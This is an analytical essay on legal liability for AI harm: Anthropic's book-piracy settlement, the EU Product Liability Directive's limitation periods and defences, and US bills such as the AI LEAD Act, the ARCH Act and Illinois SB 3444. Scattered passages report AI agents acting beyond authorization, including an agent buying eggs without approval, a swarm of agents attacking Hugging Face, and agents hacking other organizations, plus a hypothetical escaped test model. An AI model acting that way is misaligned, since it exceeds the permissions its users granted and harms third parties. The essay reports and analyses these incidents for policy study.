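The general threat of liability could have caused Anthropic's switch to buying books, but the authors' suit can't have, because Anthropic appointed Turvey six months before they sued. Authors had sued OpenAI and Meta in the summer of 2023, and music publishers had sued Anthropic over song lyrics that October. Anthropic's own staff gave legal reasons for moving away from pirated books. The company accepted weaker models and spent millions to avoid the legal risk, which is good evidence that the prospect of liability changed how one developer obtained its data.

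The Anthropic case provides little evidence about how long the prospect of a lawsuit needs to last to affect a developer's conduct. None of the messages that Alsup quoted mentions a limitation period. The people involved seem to have asked whether the company might be sued, without considering how long that risk would last. The existing law on piracy was also well known, so Anthropic, unlike Kaplow's solvent maker, didn't have to guess at a future rule.

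Anthropic's growth is another possible explanation. It had raised about $124 million by June 2021. Five million books at $20 each would have cost $100 million, so Anthropic could not have afforded to buy the LibGen collection. If it had obeyed the law, it would probably have trained on fewer books or on other text. By 2024 it had billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, so it could afford the books and had far more to lose in court.

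The switch also did little for authors. A used book brings its author no royalty, and Turvey dropped the talks that might have produced licenses. Liability led Anthropic to choose the cheapest method it thought was lawful, and Alsup later agreed that it was. At Meta, legal strategy seems to have discouraged licensing. Messages filed in a separate authors' suit show an employee warning that licensing even one book would undermine the company's fair use defense.

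### Records that help the other side

Anthropic's records made the class action possible. The LibGen and PiLiMi downloads came with catalogs listing titles, authors, publishers and ISBNs, and Anthropic used such data to remove duplicates and choose books to buy. The plaintiffs' lawyers could use the same catalogs to work out whose books Anthropic had copied. Books3 had little more than filenames, one of which was "math", and this was a major reason Alsup refused to certify a class for Books3.

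A developer could conclude that it is safer to know less about its own data. Courts have some ways to discourage this, such as holding gaps in the evidence against the developer, as Alsup did when he ruled on fair use in the case against Anthropic. The company had said that it could not count all the copies it had made, and it had taken back a spreadsheet showing what went into various training runs after giving it to the authors' lawyers. This approach works only when claimants already know enough to sue, so a duty to keep records may also be needed.

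OpenAI's conduct is the clearest example of missing data, though its motive is disputed. In 2022, before any author had sued it, OpenAI deleted two datasets of books taken from LibGen. It first said it deleted them because it had stopped using them, and later argued that its reasons were protected by attorney-client privilege. In November 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion. A company may delete unused files for ordinary reasons, and deleting them does not undo the copying. But it can make the copying much harder to prove, and a longer limitation period gives a company that fears a suit more reason to delete the files.

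### A large bill or a small one?

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement would have been a much heavier penalty in 2022 than it was in 2025. When the company finished downloading in July 2022, it had raised about $700 million since its founding. The settlement would have been about twice that amount, and the company could not have paid it. On September 2, 2025, eight days after the parties agreed on terms, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, and that its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year. The settlement was about 12% of that funding round, about 30% of a year's revenue, and less than 1% of the company's value.

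Even so, Anthropic did not have to pay the settlement all at once. The agreement spreads it over four installments, the last due in September 2027, and makes the later ones due sooner if the company raises enough money. The stock market listing in November 2026 was easily large enough to make the remaining balance due within 30 days of closing. By then, the whole settlement was about 1% of Anthropic's cash on hand.

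The settlement evidently did not deter investors, and a developer could reasonably treat a bill of that size as a cost of growing quickly. But $3,000 per book is more than a hundred times the price of an ordinary book. If Anthropic had been sure in 2021 that it would have to pay that much for each registered book, it would have done better to buy those books or leave them out, unless the time it saved was worth more than $1.5 billion. The benefit is hard to estimate, especially if no commercial model used the two collections covered by the settlement.

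Rapid growth makes a startup's early decisions less sensitive to liability that comes years later. A startup that fails will have too little money to pay a judgment, and one that succeeds will probably be able to pay without much trouble, as Anthropic was. Anthropic's founders therefore had less reason in 2021 to fear a lawsuit several years away than the size of the eventual settlement suggests.

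## The EU Product Liability Directive: 10 and 25 years for software and AI

The writers who sued Anthropic had three years from discovering the copying and faced no long-stop. Someone injured by a faulty AI model in the EU will have to meet both kinds of deadline under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a product liability law from 1985. The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May from 9 December. Each of the 27 member states has to pass its own law to put the directive into effect.

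### Software becomes a product

The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage caused by their defective products. It expressly treats software as a product, whether the software runs on the customer's device or the company's servers. The preamble (European Union, *Liability for defective products*, 2024) treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. OpenAI is arguing in San Francisco that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, but the directive largely settles that question in Europe.

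A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect. Courts have to consider a product's ability to keep learning after release, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes.

Courts will have to decide whether the directive covers harm caused by a chatbot's answers. It may not, because information is not a product. A publisher isn't strictly liable under the directive for what an e-book contains, and a developer might argue that a chatbot's bad medical advice is also information. The injured user could reply that, unlike a book, software causes this damage by running, which the preamble covers.

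The directive compensates people, not companies, for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damaged property and lost private data. It does not cover financial loss, privacy breaches or discrimination on their own, so the reporter whose OpenAI agent bought $31.43 of eggs could not claim under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about companies that sell AI agents under their own brand.

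The directive also makes it harder for a developer to avoid liability by leaving drug dosing to a small firm that agrees to bear the claims. If the model is defective and makes the firm's software defective, the patient can still sue the developer as the maker of a component. Under the agreement, the developer can only try to recover the money from the firm, which may be unable to pay. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the firm's own design or instructions.

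### Three deadlines for one injury

Suppose a developer releases a companion chatbot across the EU on 1 March 2027. A girl uses it every day from 2028 to 2030, between the ages of 11 and 13. She seems well until 2039, 12 years after the release, when a psychiatrist diagnoses her with a serious disorder at the age of 22. In June 2040 researchers publish a study that traces such disorders to a feature of this chatbot.

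| Deadline | Clock starts | Last date to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Three years from knowledge | June 2040 | June 2043 |
| Ten years from release | March 2027 | March 2037 |
| 25 years from release, for an injury slow to emerge | March 2027 | March 2052 |

The three-year limitation period starts when the injured person knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a company that is liable for it. The woman learned only of the damage from her diagnosis, so her three years start with the study. The ten-year long-stop ended two years before the diagnosis, but a 25-year long-stop applies instead when the slow onset of an injury keeps someone from suing in time. She can therefore sue until June 2043. If the study had come out in January 2052, she would have had only two months to sue before the 25-year long-stop ended.

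The longer period depends on when the symptoms appeared. If the girl had fallen ill in 2029 and her doctors had blamed puberty, her injury would not have been slow to emerge, even if nobody suspected the chatbot until 2040. Her claim would probably have expired in March 2037. A court could read "latency" more generously, but the preamble refers to symptoms that are slow to emerge "according to medical evidence". The patient with the kidney damage would have the same problem if the audit had found the dosing errors in 2038, since the damage was obvious in 2031.

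This is a serious limit for AI, where the cause of an injury may stay hidden much longer than the injury itself. The 25-year period suits drugs and chemicals better, but it can be too short even for them. A 25-year period starting in 1978 would have ended a year before doctors diagnosed Hans Moor's mesothelioma.

National law determines whether the three-year period pauses while the claimant is a child. The directive does not provide for pausing the long-stops, so if the girl fell ill in 2029, she or her parents on her behalf would have to sue by March 2037, when she would be 20.

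By 2040 the developer may have deleted its test records. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court must presume the defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to qualify for this second presumption. The second presumption could still help if the developer deleted the records years earlier, but the first may not, because the developer must disclose only the evidence at its disposal.

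### Which updates start a new ten years

The ten-year period starts again when someone substantially modifies the product. Where product safety law does not define substantial modification, the directive sets two conditions. The change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the existing one or increase the risk. A software update or an AI system's continuous learning can meet this test. Smaller updates do not restart the period.

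If the developer updated the dosing model in 2033 to make it more polite, the clock would not restart. Retraining it to make fewer dosing errors probably wouldn't restart the clock either, because the risk would fall. Letting the model order drugs without a doctor's approval would change what it does and add a hazard, so a new ten-year period would probably run to 2043. Retraining therefore probably restarts the clock when it gives the model new and riskier abilities, regardless of how many of its weights change.

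A developer could try to avoid the restart by anticipating later changes in its risk assessment. If its 2027 assessment had mentioned that the model might one day order drugs, the developer could argue that the change was not substantial. But the same document would be evidence that the developer knew of the danger in 2027.

When the original manufacturer substantially modifies a product, the new period appears to cover the whole product, including flaws that the update didn't change. By contrast, a new part on a small American aircraft starts a new period only for claims about that part. A separate company that substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer, but it can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part the modification didn't affect.

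Gradual change is harder to date. OpenAI moved away from its nonprofit structure over several years, and a model that learns continuously could also become a very different product without any single change that a court would call substantial. Long-term users would then have only the rest of the original ten years to sue.

### What science could have discovered

Under the development risk defense, a company is not liable if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is based on the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a developer can't use the defense just because it was unaware of the relevant research.

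The defense could greatly weaken the 25-year period, because a few months of testing before release would probably miss an injury that takes 15 years to emerge. If courts accepted the defense in four out of five such cases, the extra 15 years would add only a fifth as much liability as they would without it.

Claimants still have a chance, however, because the company has to prove that nobody could have found the defect. Families were already suing OpenAI in 2026 over harm they said ChatGPT had caused their children, so a developer that released a companion chatbot in 2027 could hardly claim that the general danger was unknown. It might still claim that nobody could have found the particular flaw.

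The defense is also harder to use while the manufacturer controls the product, which includes being able to supply updates, because the relevant knowledge is then not fixed on release day. If a test for the chatbot's flaw first became possible in 2032 and the developer left the chatbot running unchanged, the developer could not use the defense against a child who started using the chatbot in 2033. It is less clear whether the defense would work against the girl who stopped in 2030. The wording refers to knowledge "during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control", which could include what scientists learned in 2032, but a court might think it unfair to hold the company to knowledge that did not exist when the harm occurred.

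A manufacturer that still controls its software also can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale, if the cause was a faulty update or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A company that publishes a model's weights can't update other people's copies, so it could argue that its control over them ended at publication. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to prefer open-weight releases, which they can't take back.

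Kaplow's solvent maker would pay for a $3 million test if it expected to be liable for the harm. The defense preserves that incentive when the test already exists, because the maker could not claim the defect was undiscoverable. But it weakens the incentive to invent a new test, because a successful one would remove the maker's defense. Many of the important tests for frontier models have not been invented yet, so the weaker incentive to invent tests could matter more than the preserved incentive to use existing ones.

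States can keep existing laws that exclude the defense, or exclude it for particular kinds of product if they can show that this serves the public interest and goes no further than necessary. Finland excludes it altogether, Hungary restricts it for medicines, and Germany excludes it for genetic engineering products, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A Finnish user of the companion chatbot could therefore win a case that a German user would lose on the same facts. A state that wanted the 25-year period to matter for AI could exclude the defense for chatbots that children use.

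### Free and open models

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that posts a model online for anyone to use and change would normally be exempt, and so would most nonprofits. If a company then builds dosing software on the university's model, the company, not the university, is liable for the model's defects. A person who downloads the model and uses it directly has nobody to sue under the directive.

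Giving software away is not enough to qualify for the open-source exemption. Supplying software in exchange for personal data is usually commercial, and a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services would have trouble showing that the two are unrelated. Januschewsky (2026), writing in *Neue Produkthaftung* as a small Austrian software maker, doubts that the exemption would cover a free tool on a company's website. The directive's preamble describes open-source software as free to use, modify and redistribute, but many developers publish their weights under licenses that restrict what users can do. A frontier developer that publishes a model should probably assume that the directive applies.

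### Late states and older models

Many states will miss the deadline. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and 12 with draft laws. Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia and Romania had taken first steps but had not published a draft. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

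Germany has since completed its new law, which parliament passed on 8 October and the government published on 27 October. Austria published a draft in October and consulted on it until 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament, Januschewsky reports.

The European Commission can take late states to court, starting with a formal letter that gives them two months to reply. Until a state has written the directive into law, injured people generally can't enforce it against a private company, though they may be able to claim compensation from the state. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) expect the late states mostly to copy the directive's text, but warn that the remaining differences will encourage claimants to choose the most favorable country. Finland and Sweden, for example, have proposed dropping the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties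 of proof.

The new rules do not apply retroactively. Models that developers placed on the EU market by 8 December 2026, including the chatbots that most Europeans use today, stay under the 1985 directive, which has the three-year and ten-year periods but no 25-year extension and does not mention software. A substantial modification would bring one of these models under the new rules, because the preamble treats the modified model as a new product.

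The directive also excludes products that a company has neither placed on the market nor put into service. If a model under test escaped and damaged other people's computers, the owners would probably have to rely on national law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over who should pay for such harm. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove, but formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025 (Touati, Stoliarchuk et al., 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*).

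### The dispute over insurance

Businesses object that they may be unable to insure the new risks. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a German insurance-trade release, warns brokers that existing policies may leave their clients with gaps in cover. The concern is reasonable, although brokers earn money by selling more cover. The 1985 directive let states cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from the same defect at no less than 70 million ECU, the forerunner of the euro. The new directive forbids caps, so insurers can no longer rely on a legal maximum, and a flaw in one model can injure people in every country where it is on sale. Pollution insurers left the American market in the 1980s partly because they could not predict their losses.

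Limiting liability in response to the insurance objection would leave the loss with the injured person, who is even less able to insure against an unknown flaw in a chatbot. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member of the European Parliament on the wider AI debate: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". That is a good argument for making the company responsible, but a startup may have no money or insurance in 2052. The directive allows but does not require states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people whose defendant is insolvent or no longer exists. The Commission must report on the availability of insurance by December 2030.

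### What researchers could measure

There is no evidence yet on whether the directive makes developers more careful. In its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), Wolf Theiss expects even court rulings on the new rules to take some time.

Comparing Finland with its neighbors would reveal little about how developers design models, since they usually sell the same one across Europe. Comparing European and American versions of a chatbot would be more useful, for instance to see whether limits on children's use appear in Europe first, but other European laws could explain the difference. A better test would compare a harm the directive covers, such as psychological injury, with one it doesn't, such as lost money. If developers' testing for psychological injury grew faster after December 2026 than their testing for financial loss, liability would be a plausible reason.

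The effect of the 25-year period will be the hardest to isolate. No claim can depend on it before December 2036, ten years after the first products come under the rules. Until then, researchers could study how long developers keep their test records and whether any insurer will sell cover for claims made more than ten years after a release.

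## US bills that set periods for AI harm or reach back in time

The new EU rules leave models already on the market under the old directive, but a bill before the US Senate would let people sue developers over harm that happened before the bill became law. Other American proposals set time limits for claims, and one in Illinois would remove liability for some catastrophes. The table compares the four most detailed texts.

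| Proposal | Status | Time to sue | Older models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Went to a Senate committee in September 2025 | 4 years from discovering harm and cause | Covered, including past harm |
| ARCH Act | Model bill for states | 6 years from discovering injury | Unclear |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Model bill for states | The state's existing period | Covered for future harm |
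| Illinois SB 3444 | In a Senate committee in April 2026 | No suit if the developer meets conditions | Shielded only if it published safety documents before release |

### Four years from discovery, however old the model

Democratic Senator Dick Durbin and Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which the Senate referred to its Judiciary Committee. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, someone other than Durbin, who is retiring, will have to reintroduce it.

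The bill treats AI systems as products. It makes developers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects, and also liable for careless design, poor warnings and broken promises. It covers more kinds of harm than the EU directive, including financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress.

A claimant has four years to sue from the day they discovered, or with reasonable care should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. There is no long-stop. If the audit of the dosing model had come in 2038, seven years after the patient's kidney damage, the patient could have sued until 2042. Under the EU directive, the claim would probably have expired in 2037.

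The period pauses for children. Suppose a ten-year-old boy develops an eating disorder in 2024 after months of talking to a companion chatbot, and his parents find the conversations that year. If the bill passed, an adult in the same position would have until 2028 to sue. The boy's four years would start on his eighteenth birthday in 2032, so he could sue until 2036, even though the chatbot's release and his illness both came before the law. His parents could also claim for their own losses, but only until 2028 because they are adults.

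Many states pause their limitation periods for children, so even without the bill the boy might be able to sue until his twenties. But he would then have to persuade a court that a chatbot is a product, or prove negligence.

The period also pauses for adults who can't make decisions about their legal rights because of mental illness. If a chatbot caused the illness, the injury itself could pause the period, and with no long-stop the pause could last for life. A pending lawsuit against a developer or a deployer (a business that uses the model) also pauses the period. The kidney patient could apparently sue the clinic in 2035, lose in 2039, and still have three years left to sue the developer.

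For adults, the discovery rule limits how far back the bill reaches. If it became law in March 2027, an adult who had known of the harm and its cause since before March 2023 would be too late to sue under it. ChatGPT had been public for only about four months by then, so the bill would cover almost every injury from the current generation of chatbots.

### Six years, and a shorter limit for open weights

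The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for states. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage within a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims could sue within six years of when they discovered the injury or reasonably should have. The bill doesn't mention discovery of the cause, so a victim who knew of an injury but not that AI was involved might run out of time.

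The template also makes developers that publish a model's weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that happen within five years of the release. The five-year limit applies to when the harm occurs, so a victim harmed in the fifth year would still have six years from discovery to sue.

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights on March 1, 2027. On May 1, 2032, five years and two months later, criminals use a copy to shut down a regional power grid for a week. The special rule no longer applies, but the template's general rule, which has no end date, makes developers strictly liable for "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model". If the special rule replaces the general one for open weights, the grid operator has no claim under the act. If it only adds to the general one, the operator can sue until 2038.

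A court would probably choose the first reading, because specific rules usually override general ones and the five-year limit would achieve very little on the second. The operator's lawyers could answer that the limit still has a purpose, since it also covers models that other people derive from the weights. The operator could sue for negligence under either reading, because the template leaves existing claims alone. A legislature that adopted the template could add a sentence saying which reading applies.

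On the first reading, developers would be exposed to liability for less time if they published a model than if they kept it on their own servers. That looks backwards, because nobody can recall the published copies. The best argument for the limit is that by 2032 attackers would probably have much stronger models, so the old one would add little to the danger.

The ARCH Act would take effect 90 days after a state passed it, and does not mention models released earlier. A companion template, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, applies to any harm that occurs after it takes effect, no matter when the developer released the model. This rule would be only mildly retroactive for a hosted model, because the developer would have 90 days to correct or withdraw it. A developer that had published weights in 2025 could do nothing to reduce its new liability.

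The companion template has no limitation period of its own. It makes frontier models products under the state's existing law, so a state's long-stop for products, such as the 15 years in Texas, would apply to them. It also requires developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years after release. A court could hold missing records against the developer. But the maker of the dosing model could lawfully delete its 2027 test results in March 2033, a year before the audit that found the errors. A duty to keep records until the long-stop expired would prevent this.

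### Clauses that make customers pay

A developer that leaves drug dosing to a small firm can protect itself with an indemnity clause that requires the firm to reimburse it for any claims. The Future of Life Institute (2026) objects that such firms have little ability to test or fix the model. Both of its templates void these clauses.

If the patient wins $10 million from the developer, a valid clause lets the developer demand the whole sum from the dosing firm, although a firm with $1 million can pay only a tenth of it. If the clause is void, the developer bears the full loss. Voiding the clause therefore matters most when the customer, such as a bank or hospital chain, could have paid in full.

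The AI LEAD Act is less clear. It makes a term in a developer's contract with a deployer unenforceable if the term waives rights or "unreasonably limits liability". An indemnity clause does not obviously do either, because the victim can still collect from the developer, which then collects from the deployer. A deployer that had to pay in place of an insolvent developer could seek reimbursement, but there might be little to recover.

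The ARCH Act's version may be too broad, because it voids any clause that requires "a person other than a frontier AI developer" to indemnify a developer for liability under the act. Read literally, that includes an insurance company. Without valid insurance, a developer would be less able to pay victims and would lose the early warning of risk that an insurer's inspections and premiums provide. The companion template avoids the problem by voiding only indemnities from firms that distribute or use the model.

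A state that voided existing contracts would also have to comply with the US Constitution's Contracts Clause, which restricts state laws that impair agreements already made. Courts allow some such laws if they serve a significant public purpose by reasonable means. Voiding only clauses in future contracts would avoid most of that risk and let developers price the liability into their licenses.

### Proposals for agents that hack

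Two newer federal proposals respond to incidents in which AI agents broke into other organizations' computers. In one incident, a swarm of roughly 1,000 agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues that the law needs to change to hold companies liable for such conduct.

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act at the end of September 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on October 1 that they had introduced it, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, the next day described it as planned. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Developers would face civil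 and criminal liability if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft on October 7, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*) and make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

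Press coverage of the two proposals mentions no time limits, but existing law would supply them if the bills don't. The hacking law allows a civil suit within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. A hospital that noticed corrupted records in 2028 might have only until 2030 to sue, even if it didn't learn until 2031 that an AI agent was responsible. If the CLAIM Act creates a new federal right to sue without its own period, a general statute would allow four years from when the claim accrues, which courts don't always count from discovery. Drafters who want to cover attacks that are hard to trace should copy the AI LEAD Act and start the period when the victim learns of both the harm and its cause.

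### What the Constitution allows

When a new statute might apply to past events, a federal court first asks whether Congress clearly stated how far back it reaches. If Congress did not, the court presumes that the statute does not add to anyone's liability for past conduct. The Supreme Court set out this test in the leading case, *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf left her job at a Texas factory in 1986 after a co-worker sexually harassed her. In 1991, while her appeal was pending, Congress allowed victims of such discrimination to claim damages. The Supreme Court refused to apply the new remedy to her case.

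The AI LEAD Act would easily pass that test. Its last section applies the Act to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm or the conduct came earlier. Superfund had no such statement, so courts had to infer retroactivity from its verb tenses and deadlines. State courts generally apply a similar presumption against retroactivity, so developers would have a good argument that the ARCH Act does not cover a model they released before it took effect.

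A clear statement does not settle whether the law is constitutional. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that the bill's reach could raise due process concerns, meaning it might be too arbitrary or unfair to be upheld.

Two cases about coal companies show how much room Congress has to impose liability for past conduct. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), mine operators challenged a law that made them compensate miners disabled by black lung disease, including some who had left the industry before the law existed. The Supreme Court upheld the law because Congress could reasonably spread the cost of the disease to the companies that had profited from the miners' work. The justices said they might hesitate to approve such liability as a deterrent, since the operators might not have known of the danger or might have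 relied on the law at the time.

In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a 1992 law as applied to a company that had left coal mining in 1965. The law required the company to pay for the health care of more than 1,000 retired miners. Four justices thought this took the company's property without compensation, because the liability was severe, out of proportion to the company's past role, and not something it could have anticipated. Justice Kennedy rejected that reasoning but cast the fifth vote against the law because he found that it violated due process. Companies have since used the case to challenge Superfund, but appeals courts have rejected these challenges.

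The AI LEAD Act is closer to the first case. It would reach back a few years, to companies that are mostly still selling the same kind of product and could have foreseen many of the injuries. It would probably survive a constitutional challenge, at least for compensation. Its weakest part lets the US attorney general seek civil penalties with no stated maximum, including for past conduct. In *Landgraf* the Court warned that retroactive punitive damages would raise a serious constitutional question, and a penalty for conduct that was lawful at the time raises much the same question. If a court struck down the penalties, the rest of the act would remain.

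The sponsors could have chosen a safer justification for the bill's retroactive section. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, Durbin said the bill would force companies to develop their products with safety in mind. That supports liability for future releases, but in the black lung case the justices doubted that deterrence could justify retroactive liability. If Congress keeps the section, it would do better to explain in the bill why developers should bear these losses instead of the people they injured.

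### Reopening claims that have expired

Legislatures have less power to revive expired criminal cases than civil ones. Until 1994, California's deadline for prosecuting many cases of child sexual abuse was three years. The state then allowed prosecutors to revive old cases, and in 1998 they charged Marion Stogner with abuse between 1955 and 1973. In *Stogner v. California* (2003), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a state can't revive a prosecution once the deadline has passed, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. Legislatures can still lengthen a deadline that hasn't passed.

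Hawley and Murphy's new crimes could therefore not apply to agents that a company had already released. Prosecutors would have to use the existing hacking law, usually within five years of the offense. Congress could extend that period for an offense committed in 2026, but only if it acted before the period ended in 2031.

Since *Campbell v. Holt* (1885), the Supreme Court has accepted that a legislature can generally revive an expired civil claim without violating the federal Constitution. State constitutions may still forbid it. Utah's highest court struck down a revival law for child abuse claims in 2020, while Maryland's upheld one in 2025.

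In 2023, Maryland abolished all time limits on civil suits over child sexual abuse, including claims that had expired decades earlier. The Catholic Archdiocese of Baltimore filed for bankruptcy two days before the law took effect. Churches and schools argued that a 2017 law, which barred suits against institutions once the victim turned 38, had given them a permanent right not to face these claims. The legislature had called that limit a statute of repose, or long-stop. In February 2025, the state's supreme court held by four votes to three that the 2017 limit was an ordinary limitation period despite its label, and that a defendant gains no lasting right when such a period runs out.

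The Maryland case suggests that legislators should be careful with long-stops. If they set a three-year limitation period in 2027 and it proves too short, later legislators may be able to lengthen it and reopen old claims. If they set a ten-year long-stop, courts in many states might treat an AI developer's freedom from suit after ten years as a right that no later law can remove. Congress had an easier task when it set aside North Carolina's long-stop for the families at Camp Lejeune, because the federal government was the defendant.

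Reviving expired claims can also cost more than legislators expect. Thousands of people came forward in Maryland, many of them alleging abuse in the state's own juvenile detention centers. In April 2025, two months after the ruling, the legislature sharply reduced the maximum that victims could recover in new suits.

### How much warning developers have had

The fairness objection to the AI LEAD Act is that a company that released a chatbot in 2023 chose its tests, prices and insurance under the law at the time, and can't go back to run another test or charge its customers more. Senate Judiciary Committee staff note in a summary of the bill that it does not prescribe particular steps for developers. That leaves companies free to innovate, but they would have little to go on when judging afterwards whether their old tests were good enough.

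The strength of the objection depends on which part of the bill a claimant uses. Developers already had a duty to take reasonable care, so a company that designed a product carelessly in 2023 can hardly claim it relied on being allowed to. Strict liability for defects is a bigger change, because courts had usually treated software as a service rather than a product. That treatment was in doubt by May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI. The change is greatest for purely financial or reputational losses, for which negligence law often gives no remedy.

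Developers have also known since September 2025 that senators from both parties wanted to cover past conduct. As Kaplow argued, a company that expects a retroactive law has a reason to take care before it passes. But developers may doubt that one will pass, because most bills in Congress fail and the White House has sent mixed signals. The Fulcrum describes a federal framework under which developers would not be held responsible for other people's misuse of their tools, and Congress would avoid open-ended liability. By October 2026 the administration was praising lawsuits. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. On October 9 the president's AI task force warned developers to disclose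 incidents and remedy "any and all harm".

Those statements gave general notice that a developer might have to pay, but they concerned existing law. Experts Eastland consulted doubted that existing law was strong enough, and the hacking law's intent requirement is hard to apply to a machine. In 2026, a cautious lawyer would have told a developer to expect negligence suits, prepare for product liability suits, and treat a retroactive federal statute as possible but unlikely.

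A fairer version of the bill would allow claims for carelessness over any period, because the duty to take care is old. It would apply strict liability only to releases and updates after September 29, 2025, the day the senators published the text. The UK did something similar with its investment bill, which let the government review takeovers completed from the day after the bill was introduced. The boy harmed in 2024 could still sue, but he would have to prove carelessness. That would be hard, because he would need the company's test records, and the companion template's duty to keep records does not cover tests from before it took effect.

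### OpenAI and the Illinois shield

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced Illinois SB 3444 in February 2026. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reports that it would protect frontier developers from civil liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. The harm would have to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report before release. A developer can also comply by accepting the safety requirements of the EU's code of practice or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

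The limitation period would not matter for a developer that met the conditions, because victims of a merely careless release would never have a claim. The ARCH Act covers harm on nearly the same scale but would make the developer pay without proof of carelessness.

OpenAI accepted some embarrassment by sending a member of its policy staff to testify for the bill. An advocate who opposed the bill said that 90% of people polled in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability. Businesses don't usually give up political goodwill to remove a risk they consider negligible, so the testimony is reasonable evidence that OpenAI cares about being sued over a catastrophe.

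OpenAI's support for the bill is weaker evidence that the risk of being sued makes it more careful. A company may want a shield to reassure investors, lower its insurance costs or avoid years of litigation, even if it would run the same safety tests without one. OpenAI gave a different reason, that inconsistent state laws cause friction without improving safety much, and the bill would lapse if Congress adopted overlapping rules. OpenAI had also already signed the EU's code of practice, so it could probably have qualified for the shield with little extra work.

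The shield would start at $1 billion of damage, a small fraction of what OpenAI is worth, so the company could pay for many of the disasters that the bill covers. This suggests that OpenAI had reason to fear lawsuits over those disasters. The threat of being sued should have some force there, if not for catastrophes that would bankrupt the company.

Anthropic opposed the bill, although it would have qualified for the same protection. It may have thought that liability would put more pressure on less careful competitors, or it may have valued its reputation for safety more than that protection. Cunningham wrote in April that it was "highly unlikely that the final product will include sweeping liability relief".

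## How long exposure for AI harm should last

The EU directive will end most claims over an AI model ten years after release and some after 25. The AI LEAD Act has no long-stop, and the ARCH Act's special rule for published weights covers only harm that happens within five years. Nobody has good data on how long AI harm takes to appear, but some kinds clearly take much longer than others. The right period also depends on whether developers care today about damages they may have to pay in 20 years.

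### From the same day to decades later

Many AI accidents are obvious at once. For example, a reporter whose OpenAI agent bought eggs without approval could see the charge. A company may need months to notice that an agent has broken into its computers, but will rarely need decades. Almost any limitation period is long enough for such harms if it starts when the victim can learn the cause.

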